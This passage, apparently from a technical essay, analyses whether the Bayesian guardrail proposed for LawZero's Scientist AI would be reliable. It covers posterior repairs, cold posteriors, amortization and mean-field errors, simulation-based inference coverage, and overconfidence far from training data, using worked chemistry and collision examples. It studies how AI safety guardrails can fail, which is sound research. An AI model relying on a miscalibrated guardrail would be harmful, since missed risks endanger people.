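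Early applications are encouraging. White and colleagues tried prediction-oriented fitting on a polynomial and on a simulation of a contaminant moving through porous ground, where they also gave the model adjustable terms for missing physics. Prediction-oriented fitting produced better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard fitting, although they describe the work as preliminary. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) reports better calibrated predictions on synthetic and real data from misspecified Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves.

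### When a sharper posterior does better

Bayesian neural networks have shown the opposite problem. Such a network has a posterior over its weights, and its forecast averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that posterior. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that these forecasts often scored better on test data when they artificially sharpened the posterior. This is the cold posterior effect. *Priors Matter* (2025) defines it with a temperature T below 1:

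cold posterior ∝ (ordinary posterior)^(1/T)

At T = 0.1, odds of 3 to 1 become 59,049 to 1. *Priors Matter* found the same pattern in Bayesian agents that learned to play miniature video games. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, agents with colder posteriors scored higher.

Laurence Aitchison proposed one of several explanations in 2021. He argued that standard image collections are unusually clean because their makers keep images whose labels people agree on, so each label is more informative than the model assumes. In the thermometer example, this means B is smaller than A, so the corrective power A/B is above one. On this account, sharpening is the usual correction for a model that overstates the noise.

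Other explanations of the effect concern the prior or the training procedure. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell what a prior on a large network's weights implies about its predictions. It also cites findings that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, does not explain it in every model.

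The effect can also come from the approximation. Suppose a forecast is the sum of two weights, and the data determine the sum precisely but each weight only loosely. In the exact posterior, the two weights' errors largely cancel. The common mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so their errors no longer cancel. With a prior precision of 1 for each weight and a data precision of 100 for the sum, the forecast's variance is 0.010 under the exact posterior and 0.020 under the approximation. A temperature of about 0.5 corrects the approximate variance. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows in Gaussian models that a suitable cold temperature can recover the exact posterior's predictions, in which case cooling corrects an error in Q and P_n needs no repair.

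These causes may well operate together, and a better score on familiar test images doesn't show which are responsible. This matters for safety because a developer who chose the temperature by that score would also sharpen the answers to unfamiliar questions, where the reason for sharpening may not apply.

### What the repairs would do for Scientist AI

Theory C, from the earlier comparison, is exactly right about familiar compounds but assigns the true answer a probability of only 1% for new ones. Theory D assigns it 50% for new compounds and makes small errors on familiar ones. The table shows the probability each method assigns to the true answer for a new compound after plenty of data.

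| Share of new compounds in the data | Bayes' rule | Stacking or predictively oriented posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 12% |
| 1% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

Scoring the mixture helps when new compounds are rare in the data, though an answer of 12% is still badly wrong, and it doesn't help at all when they are absent. Setting aside calibration data has the same limitation, since there are no results to hold out for compounds that nobody has made. Developers could hold out whole families of known compounds, which would be a better test than a random sample but would still leave out truly unfamiliar chemistry.

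An ideal Scientist AI might need no repair, because a list of all programs already includes their mixtures. A real system would search only part of that list, so the choice of repair would affect its answers.

Repairing the update would also change what counts as a correct answer. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective whose only minimum is P_n. A repaired objective can also have a single minimum, as the predictively oriented posterior does under mild conditions, but only once the loss and the power are fixed. The Poisson example gave 1 or 1.5 depending on the loss. Bengio and colleagues could therefore claim a single correct answer only for a given prior, dataset, loss and power. The proof of epistemic caution would still work with the repaired posterior in place of P_n, because it needs only that Q gets close to its target.

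With Bayes' rule, old conclusions and a new fact are enough to compute the new conclusions, a useful property that some repairs also give up. McLatchie and colleagues point out that their posterior generally can't be updated this way, so each new observation requires solving the whole problem again. Scientist AI would receive facts both in its training data and in users' questions. With this kind of posterior, the same fact could lead to different answers depending on where it appeared.

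Widening the posterior can also make a guardrail less safe. If the posterior for the two satellites on a collision course had a standard deviation of 100 metres in each direction, the probability of a collision would be about 2%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would trigger a change of course. Tempering with a power of 1/4 doubles the standard deviation and lowers the probability to 0.5%. That figure may be better calibrated, but it is below the limit, so the guardrail would not trigger a change of course and the satellites would collide.

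## How much error does a network add when it approximates the posterior?

The trained predictor Q can be badly overconfident even when the ideal posterior P_n is not. In a large-scale test of methods for approximating posteriors in science, every method produced intervals that were too narrow on at least one problem. More computing usually reduces the error, but nobody has shown how much computing a system like Scientist AI would need.

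### Why a network has to replace the calculation

Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible explanation of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues gave an example in 2025: it is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but harder to say how likely rain is if the grass is wet, because that depends on every other kind of weather, whether someone turned on the sprinklers, and so on. With 100 unstated yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

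The traditional alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step through the possible explanations and, if it runs long enough, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It can be very slow, and it has to start again for each new question. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, during training, so that a network can answer later questions quickly. The main training methods differ in which quantity they minimise.

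| Method | Training objective |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | The average of log(q/p) over hypotheses drawn from the approximation q, where p is the exact posterior |
| Neural posterior estimation | The log-loss on the true parameter values behind simulated data |
| Prior-fitted network | The log-loss on a held-out data point from datasets simulated from the prior |
| GFlowNet | The squared difference between the log-probability of building a hypothesis and the log of its prior times likelihood, after allowing for an unknown constant |

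Variational inference can fit an approximation q to the posterior p without computing p exactly. The log-probability of the data equals the KL divergence between q and p plus a quantity that a computer can estimate. The log-probability doesn't depend on q, so adjusting q to raise that quantity lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Neural posterior estimation and prior-fitted networks learn from simulations in which the right answer is known. In 2022 Samuel Müller and colleagues reported that prior-fitted networks could almost perfectly imitate Gaussian processes, whose exact posteriors are known. A network can therefore come very close to P_n on a well-defined problem.

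GFlowNets (generative flow networks) build hypotheses piece by piece and learn to produce each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio and his colleagues favour them for Scientist AI because training them doesn't require examples of correct theories, only a way to score each theory the network proposes. In 2025 they cautioned that researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems to handle.

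### An approximation that is too simple

Suppose a reaction has two stages, and a chemist is unsure how much hotter than planned each will run. In suitable units, each stage's excess temperature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two excesses have a correlation of 0.9 because the same unknown property of the catalyst affects both.

The simplest form of variational inference, the mean-field or factorized approximation, treats unknown quantities as independent. For normal distributions, *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the approximate variance of quantity k as 1/(Σ⁻¹)_kk, where Σ is the matrix of true variances and covariances. In this example, that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance that one stage's excess would have if the chemist already knew the other's. The true variance is 1, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 61% of the time.

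The approximation's variance shrinks because the objective heavily penalises giving weight to combinations that the exact posterior almost rules out. If the approximation treated the two stages as independent and gave each a variance of 1, it would often have one running hot and the other cool, which is very unlikely under the exact posterior. Making both distributions narrower avoids most of those combinations. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that the problem gets worse as correlations increase. At a correlation of 0.99, the reported variance would be 0.02.

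The error can be much larger for a question that involves both quantities. Suppose the vessel ruptures if the two excesses add up to more than 4. Their sum has a true variance of 3.8, so the probability of a rupture is about 2%. The factorized approximation gives the sum a variance of 0.38 and puts the probability of a rupture at about 4 in 100 billion. The approximation is underconfident about the difference between the two stages, giving it a variance of 0.38 when the true value is 0.2, as in the earlier example of two weights whose errors cancelled.

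A network trained on simulated pairs, as in neural posterior estimation, would give the correct variance of 1 for each stage. But if it still had to treat the stages as independent, it would estimate the probability of a rupture at 0.2%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the reaction under either approximation but block it under the exact posterior.

Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that fitting independent normal distributions to correlated ones always understates both the variances and the entropy, which measures how spread out the whole distribution is. In the two-stage example, ignoring the correlation raises the entropy by 0.83, but shrinking the variances lowers it by 1.66, so the result is still too concentrated.

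The true and approximate variances both shrink as data accumulate, but if the correlation stays at 0.9, the approximate variance remains 19% of the true one. A more flexible approximation helps. In an example in *To MCMC or not to MCMC*, an approximation that included correlations came very close to the posterior after 10,000 training steps. However, it needs a number for every pair of quantities, which means about 500 billion numbers for a million unknowns.

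### One network for every question

A flexible approximation can still be poor if the network outputs the wrong settings for a particular question. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured this error separately in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder pairs a model that generates images from hidden variables with an encoder, a network that takes an image and returns an approximate posterior for its hidden variables.

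The approximation gap is the distance between the exact posterior and the best approximation in the encoder's family, found by a separate search for each image. The amortization gap is the additional error from using the shared encoder's approximation instead of the best one. The table gives both gaps as KL divergences in natural-log units.

| Images | Approximating family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
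|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Factorized | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Factorized | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified photographs | Factorized | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family almost eliminated the approximation gap, but the total error fell only from 52 to 44 because the encoder still produced poor settings. The images came from the training set, so the poor settings were not caused by unfamiliar inputs. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for the factorized family from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing.

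The digit model also adapted to the approximation used in training, so training with the factorized family produced exact posteriors that a factorized distribution could approximate more closely. The best factorized approximation was only 1.43 away from the exact posterior when Cremer and colleagues trained the model with the factorized family, but about 24.6 away when they trained it with the flexible family.

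Scientist AI could have a similar bias. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that theories requiring a lot of computation would lose weight, because the network would underestimate how well they explain the data. They compared this to chemists using approximate theories for large molecules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics. That is sensible for most predictions, but if an accident depends on a complicated interaction, the network could give too little weight to the theory that predicts it because the theory is hard to compute, even though P_n gives that theory substantial probability.

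### Missing a whole group of theories

Suppose P_n gives 80% probability to theories in which a new compound is stable and 20% to theories in which an unfamiliar mechanism makes it explode. A sampler that has found only the first group could weight those theories correctly relative to each other and still give an explosion a probability near zero instead of 20%.

The training loss might be low even if the network misses the second group. Under the variational objective, this omission adds only −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. A GFlowNet's measured loss could be zero, because training compares probabilities only for theories generated during training, and the unknown constant can adjust to compensate for the missing 20%. Neural posterior estimation would penalise the omission more heavily, but only if the simulations included cases in which the unfamiliar mechanism was true.

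Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare training to searching for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. The searcher can use the shape of known ranges to guess where others might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every point on Earth. MCMC has a similar difficulty because it can stay near one mode of the posterior for a very long time before it reaches another.

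The proposed remedy is to give the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, so that it at least considers what people have already thought of. This would help if the explosive mechanism appeared in an obscure paper, but not if nobody had proposed it. GFlowNet training allows deliberate exploration, which could in principle find an unproposed mechanism, but a failed search would not show that none exists.

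### How approximate posteriors did on scientific problems

Many scientists use simulators that can generate data but can't calculate the probability of observed data. Simulation-based inference uses the simulator's output to estimate the posterior for its parameters. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested whether the actual coverage of the resulting intervals and regions matched the stated level.

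They used seven simulators:

- an artificial problem about the positions of four points
- particle collisions
- the spread of an infection across a grid
- a queue of customers
- populations of predators and prey
- streams of stars disturbed by dark matter
- gravitational waves from colliding black holes

The methods Hermans and colleagues tested included networks that estimate the posterior directly and networks that estimate how much the data favour each parameter value. Other methods repeatedly focused new simulations on the most plausible values. They also tested approximate Bayesian computation, an older approach that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data.

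Hermans and colleagues trained each amortized method with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations, repeated the training five times, and checked coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated cases. The other methods compute one posterior at a time, so the researchers ran them on 300 cases for each simulation budget. The experiments took months of computation.

Every method tested was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee correct coverage. Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others. The problems had at most three parameters of interest, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse results with more parameters.

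Focusing simulations on plausible values may make overconfidence worse. If an early approximation wrongly rules out a parameter value, the method stops running simulations near it, so it never produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Scientist AI could have the same problem, because its designers propose using its own theories to generate training data for the network that answers questions.

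Averaging the posteriors from five independently trained networks consistently improved coverage, but some averages were still overconfident. The networks disagreed where training had left the answer uncertain, and their averaged posterior was wider. Training each network on a different bootstrap resample did not always help, possibly because each network then learned from fewer distinct simulations.

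Hermans and colleagues argue that coverage matters more to scientists than closeness to the exact posterior. They compare two approximations, one too narrow and one too wide, that are equally far from the posterior by a standard test. The narrow one could lead a physicist to reject the true value, while the wide one would only leave more values to investigate. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) takes the same view and describes avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than a perfect approximation.

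In 2022 Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues modified a method that trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones. The classifier outputs the probability that a pair matches, and they required its average output on matching pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs to add up to one. The exact posterior meets this condition, but an imperfect classifier that meets it tends to be less confident than the exact posterior. The resulting intervals were wide enough on every problem and simulation budget they tried. This shows that training can favour caution, but only on average and on simulated data.

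### Tests that use the model's own data

Simulation-based calibration is a standard check on a posterior approximation. Researchers draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate data from it, and use the network to generate, say, 99 draws from its approximate posterior. They then record where the true value ranks among the draws. If the network matches the exact posterior, all 100 possible ranks should appear about equally often over many repetitions. Too many ranks near the two ends suggest that the network's posterior is too narrow.

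The check takes much less computation for an amortized network than for methods that start again with each dataset, because one trained network can process thousands of simulated cases. This is an advantage of LawZero's approach. If the network is overconfident on average, developers can also correct it, for example by using its 98% intervals where they need 95% coverage.

But a network can pass such a test without learning anything from the data. Hermans and colleagues point out that a network that always returns the prior has perfect coverage. An average can also hide rare failures, as it did earlier for new compounds. If a network's 95% intervals always miss the true value in a rare 0.5% of simulated cases and have correct coverage in the rest, overall coverage falls only to about 94.5%, which a test with 5,000 cases can't reliably distinguish from 95%.

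**Real data can differ from every simulation.** Suppose an unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument measures it with an error variance of 1. A reading of 10 would occur in fewer than one in 100 billion simulations, so a training set of a million would almost certainly not include one. If a fault makes the real instrument read 10, the exact posterior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A network whose outputs level off outside its training range might return a mean of 2 with the same standard deviation.

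The network's answer is then more than four standard deviations from P_n, and P_n is unreliable because the model didn't include the fault. The two gaps can appear together because unusual data are a sign that the model may be wrong and are also the data the network was trained on least.

In 2023, Marvin Schmitt and colleagues found that neural posterior estimates became steadily less trustworthy as the real data differed more from the simulated data. They also trained a network to summarise each dataset in a few numbers, arranged so that typical simulations formed a known pattern. A real dataset that fell outside the pattern would trigger a warning. This method can't detect a wrong model if its simulations look like the real data.

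In 2025 Aayush Mishra, Schmitt and colleagues added real data to the network's training. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is the same for every parameter value. The network can therefore learn from a real dataset by reducing any variation in this ratio, even when nobody knows the true parameters. This made its answers much more robust on data unlike the simulations. The predictor proposed in the 2026 paper on Scientist AI would be trained by removing inconsistencies between its probabilities, so it could benefit in the same way. The technique brings Q closer to P_n but doesn't correct an error in P_n.

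### The Explainer

LawZero's design, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, also uses computing power when someone asks a question. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help with the answer. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how the answer depends on it. The system then averages over these possibilities, which is called Monte Carlo averaging.

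Suppose the predictor's immediate answer is that a reaction has a 2% chance of running out of control at industrial scale. The Explainer proposes the statement "an intermediate product decomposes above 150 °C". The predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%, and it gives an accident a probability of 60% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The averaged answer is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.187

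or about 19%, which would stop a guardrail from approving the reaction.

If the predictor's probabilities were consistent, averaging would return the original 2%, whichever statement the Explainer proposed. Averaging can improve the answer only because the network is inconsistent and, plausibly, estimates the separate pieces more accurately than the whole. Bengio and colleagues compare the procedure to a proof sketch, which can make someone more confident in a mathematical claim than intuition alone. But if the predictor had wrongly given the decomposition a probability of 0.1%, averaging would have lowered the answer from 2% to about 1%.

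The benefit also depends on the Explainer proposing the right statement. If it includes the decomposition in only 1% of its sets of statements, then 50 sets will miss it about 60% of the time. If one set includes it and the other 49 still give 2%, the overall average rises only to 2.3%. Drawing more sets reduces random variation but doesn't change how rarely the Explainer proposes the decomposition. A guardrail could be more cautious if it also used the highest estimate, or how much the estimates differed, since those differences reveal an inconsistency in the predictor.

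The 2026 paper partly addresses this problem. When a question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. A published warning about the decomposition would therefore get some attention if it was part of the question, but a danger that nobody had written about would get attention only if the Explainer proposed it.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

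One of LawZero's planned experiments would start from an existing language model, so it matters how closely such models already follow Bayes' rule. A useful test is whether a forecaster expects its own forecast to change in a particular direction. In the catalyst example, the forecast after two successes was 72%. It would rise to 75.6% after another success and fall to 62.9% after a failure. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each, is

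0.72 × 0.756 + 0.28 × 0.629 = 0.72

so the chemists' expected forecast equals their current one. If it didn't, they would already have a reason to change their forecast.

In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether language models had this property when they predicted further items in a sequence of examples. They found violations, and also found that the models' uncertainty did not fall with more examples as Bayes' rule requires. They concluded that the models' learning from examples was not Bayesian.

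A 2025 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues used a more practical task, in which a language model had to infer a simulated traveller's preferences from the flights they chose. As ordinary models saw more choices, they did not improve as much as a Bayesian would. Training models to imitate the predictions of an exact Bayesian calculation improved their flight recommendations, and the improvement carried over to other tasks, such as online shopping.

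The result supports LawZero's idea that a different training objective can produce better updating. But Qiu and colleagues could calculate the exact answers they used for training because the simulated traveller had a limited set of possible preferences. Scientist AI would have no such answers for most scientific questions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested a possible substitute, citing work that fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of reasoning roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. These studies used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so they are better evidence of what ordinary training doesn't guarantee than of how current models would score.

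### Would more computing remove the error?

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that only computing power would limit the accuracy of their network. It could keep generating examples and checking its probabilities against the prior and the likelihood, so it would not run out of training data as an ordinary network eventually does. Developers could also deliberately generate unusual situations for training that typical simulations would leave out.

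The experiments give this argument some support. Prior-fitted networks came very close to known posteriors, larger encoders reduced the amortization gap, and most methods in the study by Hermans and colleagues made better predictions with more simulations. But one method's predictions for the queue of customers did not improve this way. More computing power also can't remove the limits of a restricted family. In the two-stage reaction, a factorized approximation will still give a variance of 0.19 however long it trains.

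A guarantee about unlimited computing power is of little use without the rate at which the error falls as computing power grows. Suppose the typical error is 20 percentage points and must be reduced to 2 for a guardrail. Developers would need 100 times as much computing power if the error falls with its square root, and 10 billion times as much if it falls with its tenth root. The 2026 paper does not give a rate and leaves measuring this error to future work, although the conservative margins it recommends depend on the error's size.

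The same paper suggests developing a separate estimator of the network's error, so that a guardrail could be stricter when the estimated error is large. Developers could train the estimator by comparing the network's quick answers with the results of much longer calculations. This would reveal errors caused by too little computation, but if both methods missed the same group of theories, their answers would agree and the comparison would not reveal the error.

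## Does uncertainty grow far from the training data?

A Bayesian predictor's uncertainty doesn't necessarily grow as questions get further from its training data. When the data don't bear on a question, the ideal posterior P_n equals the prior, which can be very confident. Neural networks have a similar weakness, because their confidence far from the data depends largely on choices designers make before training. Proponents of Scientist AI reply that new events follow old causal mechanisms. This helps when a question combines familiar parts in a new way, but not when the answer depends on something no observation has tested.

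### When the prior decides

Chemists have run a reaction thousands of times, always below 150 °C, and now want to run it at 250 °C. Two theories fit all the results so far equally well. In the first, a single rate law holds at all temperatures and the reaction stays under control. In the second, the same rate law holds up to 200 °C, but above that a side reaction makes the vessel explode. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so if describing the side reaction takes 10 extra bits, the prior odds against the second theory are 1,024 (2^10) to 1.

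In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log-odds after the data = log-odds before the data + evidence from the data = 10 bits + 0 bits

P_n therefore assigns a probability of 99.9% to the first theory and 0.1% to an explosion, although no experiment has distinguished between the two theories. A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the reaction. Another million trials below 150 °C wouldn't change these probabilities. The ten-bit difference is only slightly more than one character of ordinary text.

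This confidence may be justified. Without some preference for simple theories, nobody could learn from experience, because a theory in which everything changes tomorrow fits today's data perfectly. If the prior matched the rate at which hidden thresholds occur in chemistry, about one such reaction in 1,025 would explode, and the 0.1% estimate would be calibrated. But the prior is based on the length of the sentence that states a theory in a chosen language, not on a count of hidden thresholds.

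A full posterior would also add up the weights of all the alternatives that fit the data. If 100 theories each predict an explosion at 250 °C, and each is 10 bits longer than the simplest theory, their combined weight is 100/1,024 of the simplest theory's. The probability of an explosion is then about 9%, and the guardrail would block the reaction. So P_n can give suitably cautious predictions far from the data, but only if the prior gives enough weight to enough alternatives. The trained predictor Q would also have to find those alternatives.

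### A straight line through a curve

If the list of theories is too short, the posterior can become less certain with distance and still be far too confident. Take a quantity that follows y = x² exactly. A researcher measures it at 100 evenly spaced points between x = 0 and x = 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, and fits a straight line. The prior treats all slopes and intercepts as equally likely. The fitted line is typically close to y = x − 0.17, which gives these forecasts for a new measurement:

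| x | Forecast with 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 ± 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.83 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.83 ± 0.22 | 4 |
| 10 | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 ± 7 | 10,000 |

The interval widens with distance because a small error in the slope matters more further out. But its width grows roughly in proportion to the distance, while the line's error grows with the square of the distance. The posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true line, and the interval covers only the uncertainty about which line is best, not the possibility of a curve.

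The same 100 points give a very different forecast at x = 10 under a different model. A quadratic curve forecasts about 100 ± 24, and a cubic averages 100 with an interval of ± 890. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the three models typically differ by no more than about 0.2.

In this case, the 100 points typically favour the true curve over the best line by about a trillion to one, so a model that included both would give the line almost no probability. But if all the points lay between 0 and 0.3, they would favour the curve by a factor of only about 1.25. The line would then forecast 3.0 ± 2.2 at x = 10, and a 10-bit prior preference for straight lines would leave the correct curve with about 0.1% of the probability.

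### New inputs and new mechanisms

Moving from x = 1 to x = 10 changes the input but not the rule y = x². Statisticians call this covariate shift, and a model may still be able to learn the right rule from old data. The rule itself can also change, for example when a supplier alters the composition of a catalyst without telling anyone. Even a perfect summary of the old data can then be wrong about familiar inputs.

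Whether a change counts as a change of mechanism or a covariate shift can depend on the variables in the model. The catalyst's success depends on humidity. If a chemist's theories leave humidity out, a move to a drier laboratory looks like a change of mechanism, because the success rate changes while every recorded input stays the same. If the theories include humidity, the move is only a change of input. A system with a rich enough set of variables could therefore treat many apparent changes of mechanism as covariate shifts, but it would still have to extrapolate correctly, which neural networks often have trouble doing.

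### How neural networks extrapolate

Many neural networks extend their fit in straight lines, like the researcher above. They are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. A ReLU classifier divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its class scores change linearly within each one. An input that keeps moving away from the data in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the leading class's score and the others generally grows linearly with distance, and the network's confidence approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network.

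If the gap between two classes' scores grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 55% at a distance of 1, 88% at 10 and 99.995% at 50, even though it has received no additional evidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, can't prevent this. With a constant of 5, the network still reaches 99.995% at a distance of 250.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel's brightness has an upper limit. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older type of network, whose scores depend on the distance to its training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the data. The rising confidence therefore comes from the architecture.

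A Bayesian treatment can limit it. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced a classifier's fixed weights with a normal distribution over weights. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the average score gap, v is its variance and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to the distance and so does the standard deviation √v. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence stops rising before it reaches 100%.

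The level at which confidence stops rising depends on how uncertain the weights are. In the example with a gap of 0.2 per unit of distance, confidence levels off at 58% if the standard deviation grows by 1 per unit, at 83% if it grows by 0.2, and at 99.8% if it grows by 0.05. All three satisfy the theorem, but a limit of 99.8% would offer little protection against overconfidence. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, in their approximation, confidence falls as the variance of the prior over weights rises, and returns to that of the ordinary network as the prior variance shrinks to zero. But a very wide prior isn't a good solution, because it also lowers confidence near the data, where high confidence is justified.

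Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), addresses the overconfidence that such networks can still show far from the training data. It adds an infinite number of ReLU features, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The uncertainty then outgrows the score gap, and confidence falls to 50%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar effect without any Bayesian calculation by adding an extra class whose score overtakes all the others far from the training data.

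These methods succeed because their designers built in the assumption that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. That assumption is sensible for an untested reaction but would be a poor one for the conservation of energy, which physicists confidently apply to distant galaxies. Distance is also an imperfect measure of novelty. A new compound can be close to familiar compounds in the network's inputs, because its weight, size and composition are ordinary, and still react in a way that none of them do.

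### Tests on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated when the inputs change. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The correct answers stayed the same, since a distorted picture of a dog still shows a dog.

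The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into groups by confidence. The median and upper quartile are taken over the distorted versions of the test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
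| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Dropout averages the predictions of one network with different units switched off at random. The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random settings and train on the same data. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles performed best overall and that five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original on strongly distorted images, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size alone.

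Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased. Good calibration on ordinary test images usually didn't carry over to distorted ones. On a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling, which is meant to improve calibration, made the forecasts worse than no correction once the inputs had shifted.

Inputs that belonged to none of the training classes were harder still. Most methods gave confident answers when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters. In a more realistic test, classifiers learned to recognise DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and then received a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, again an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. The classifiers had no option for "none of these", so any answer about an unfamiliar class was wrong, and the only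 good response was to give it low confidence.

### When Bayesian averaging did worse than one network

The Bayesian methods in that comparison were rough approximations, so a method closer to the exact posterior might perform better on shifted data. For small networks, researchers can closely approximate the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the posterior's slope to move efficiently between settings of the weights. Each experiment can still take hours on several specialised processors.

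Averaging over many settings of a network's weights can work surprisingly poorly on corrupted images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared this Bayesian average with an ordinary network trained to find the single most probable setting. The Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated ones it classified only 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the single network. On handwritten digits with added brightness or fog, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble classified more than 90% correctly.

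Some weights have no effect on a network's predictions during training. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. Their value is zero, so multiplying it by a weight gives zero whatever the weight is. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that weight. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is exactly its prior, however many images the network trains on.

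Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes towards zero any weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image. The Bayesian average instead draws these unused weights at random from the prior. They do no harm until noise in a test image brightens those pixels. If each unused weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and noise raises 100 black pixels to full brightness, the weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each unit in the next layer.

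The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data, for instance when two inputs always add up to the same number. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

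These results concern accuracy, not calibration, but they show that moving closer to P_n can make answers worse in new conditions if P_n rests on an unsuitable prior. They also suggest that some approximations do well under shift because they differ from the exact posterior. In an ensemble, for example, training has pushed each network's unused weights towards zero.

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian average much more robust and often competitive with ensembles, but the average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The problem largely disappears in linear models because random contributions from unused weights cancel out in the average forecast.

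This repair could make things worse for novel science. Suppose a chemist has run every trial at normal pressure and wants a prediction at ten times that pressure. A network that sets the weight for pressure to zero would predict as if pressure didn't matter. The original Bayesian network would draw that weight from the prior and give widely varying predictions, which is appropriate because the trials don't show what pressure does. Ignoring an input that never varied is right for noise in the corner of an image but dangerous for a physical condition that could cause an accident, and the training data can't show which case applies.

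### Would a Bayesian learner do better than an ensemble?

AI safety researchers debating Bengio's research programme online disagreed about what its Bayesian part adds. One defender of that part pointed out that neural networks tend to rely on one of several patterns that fit the data. For example, an agent trained in a game where the coin is always on the right may learn to go right instead of to collect coins. A learner that kept track of every plausible pattern would detect that these patterns lead to different actions when the coin is on the left.

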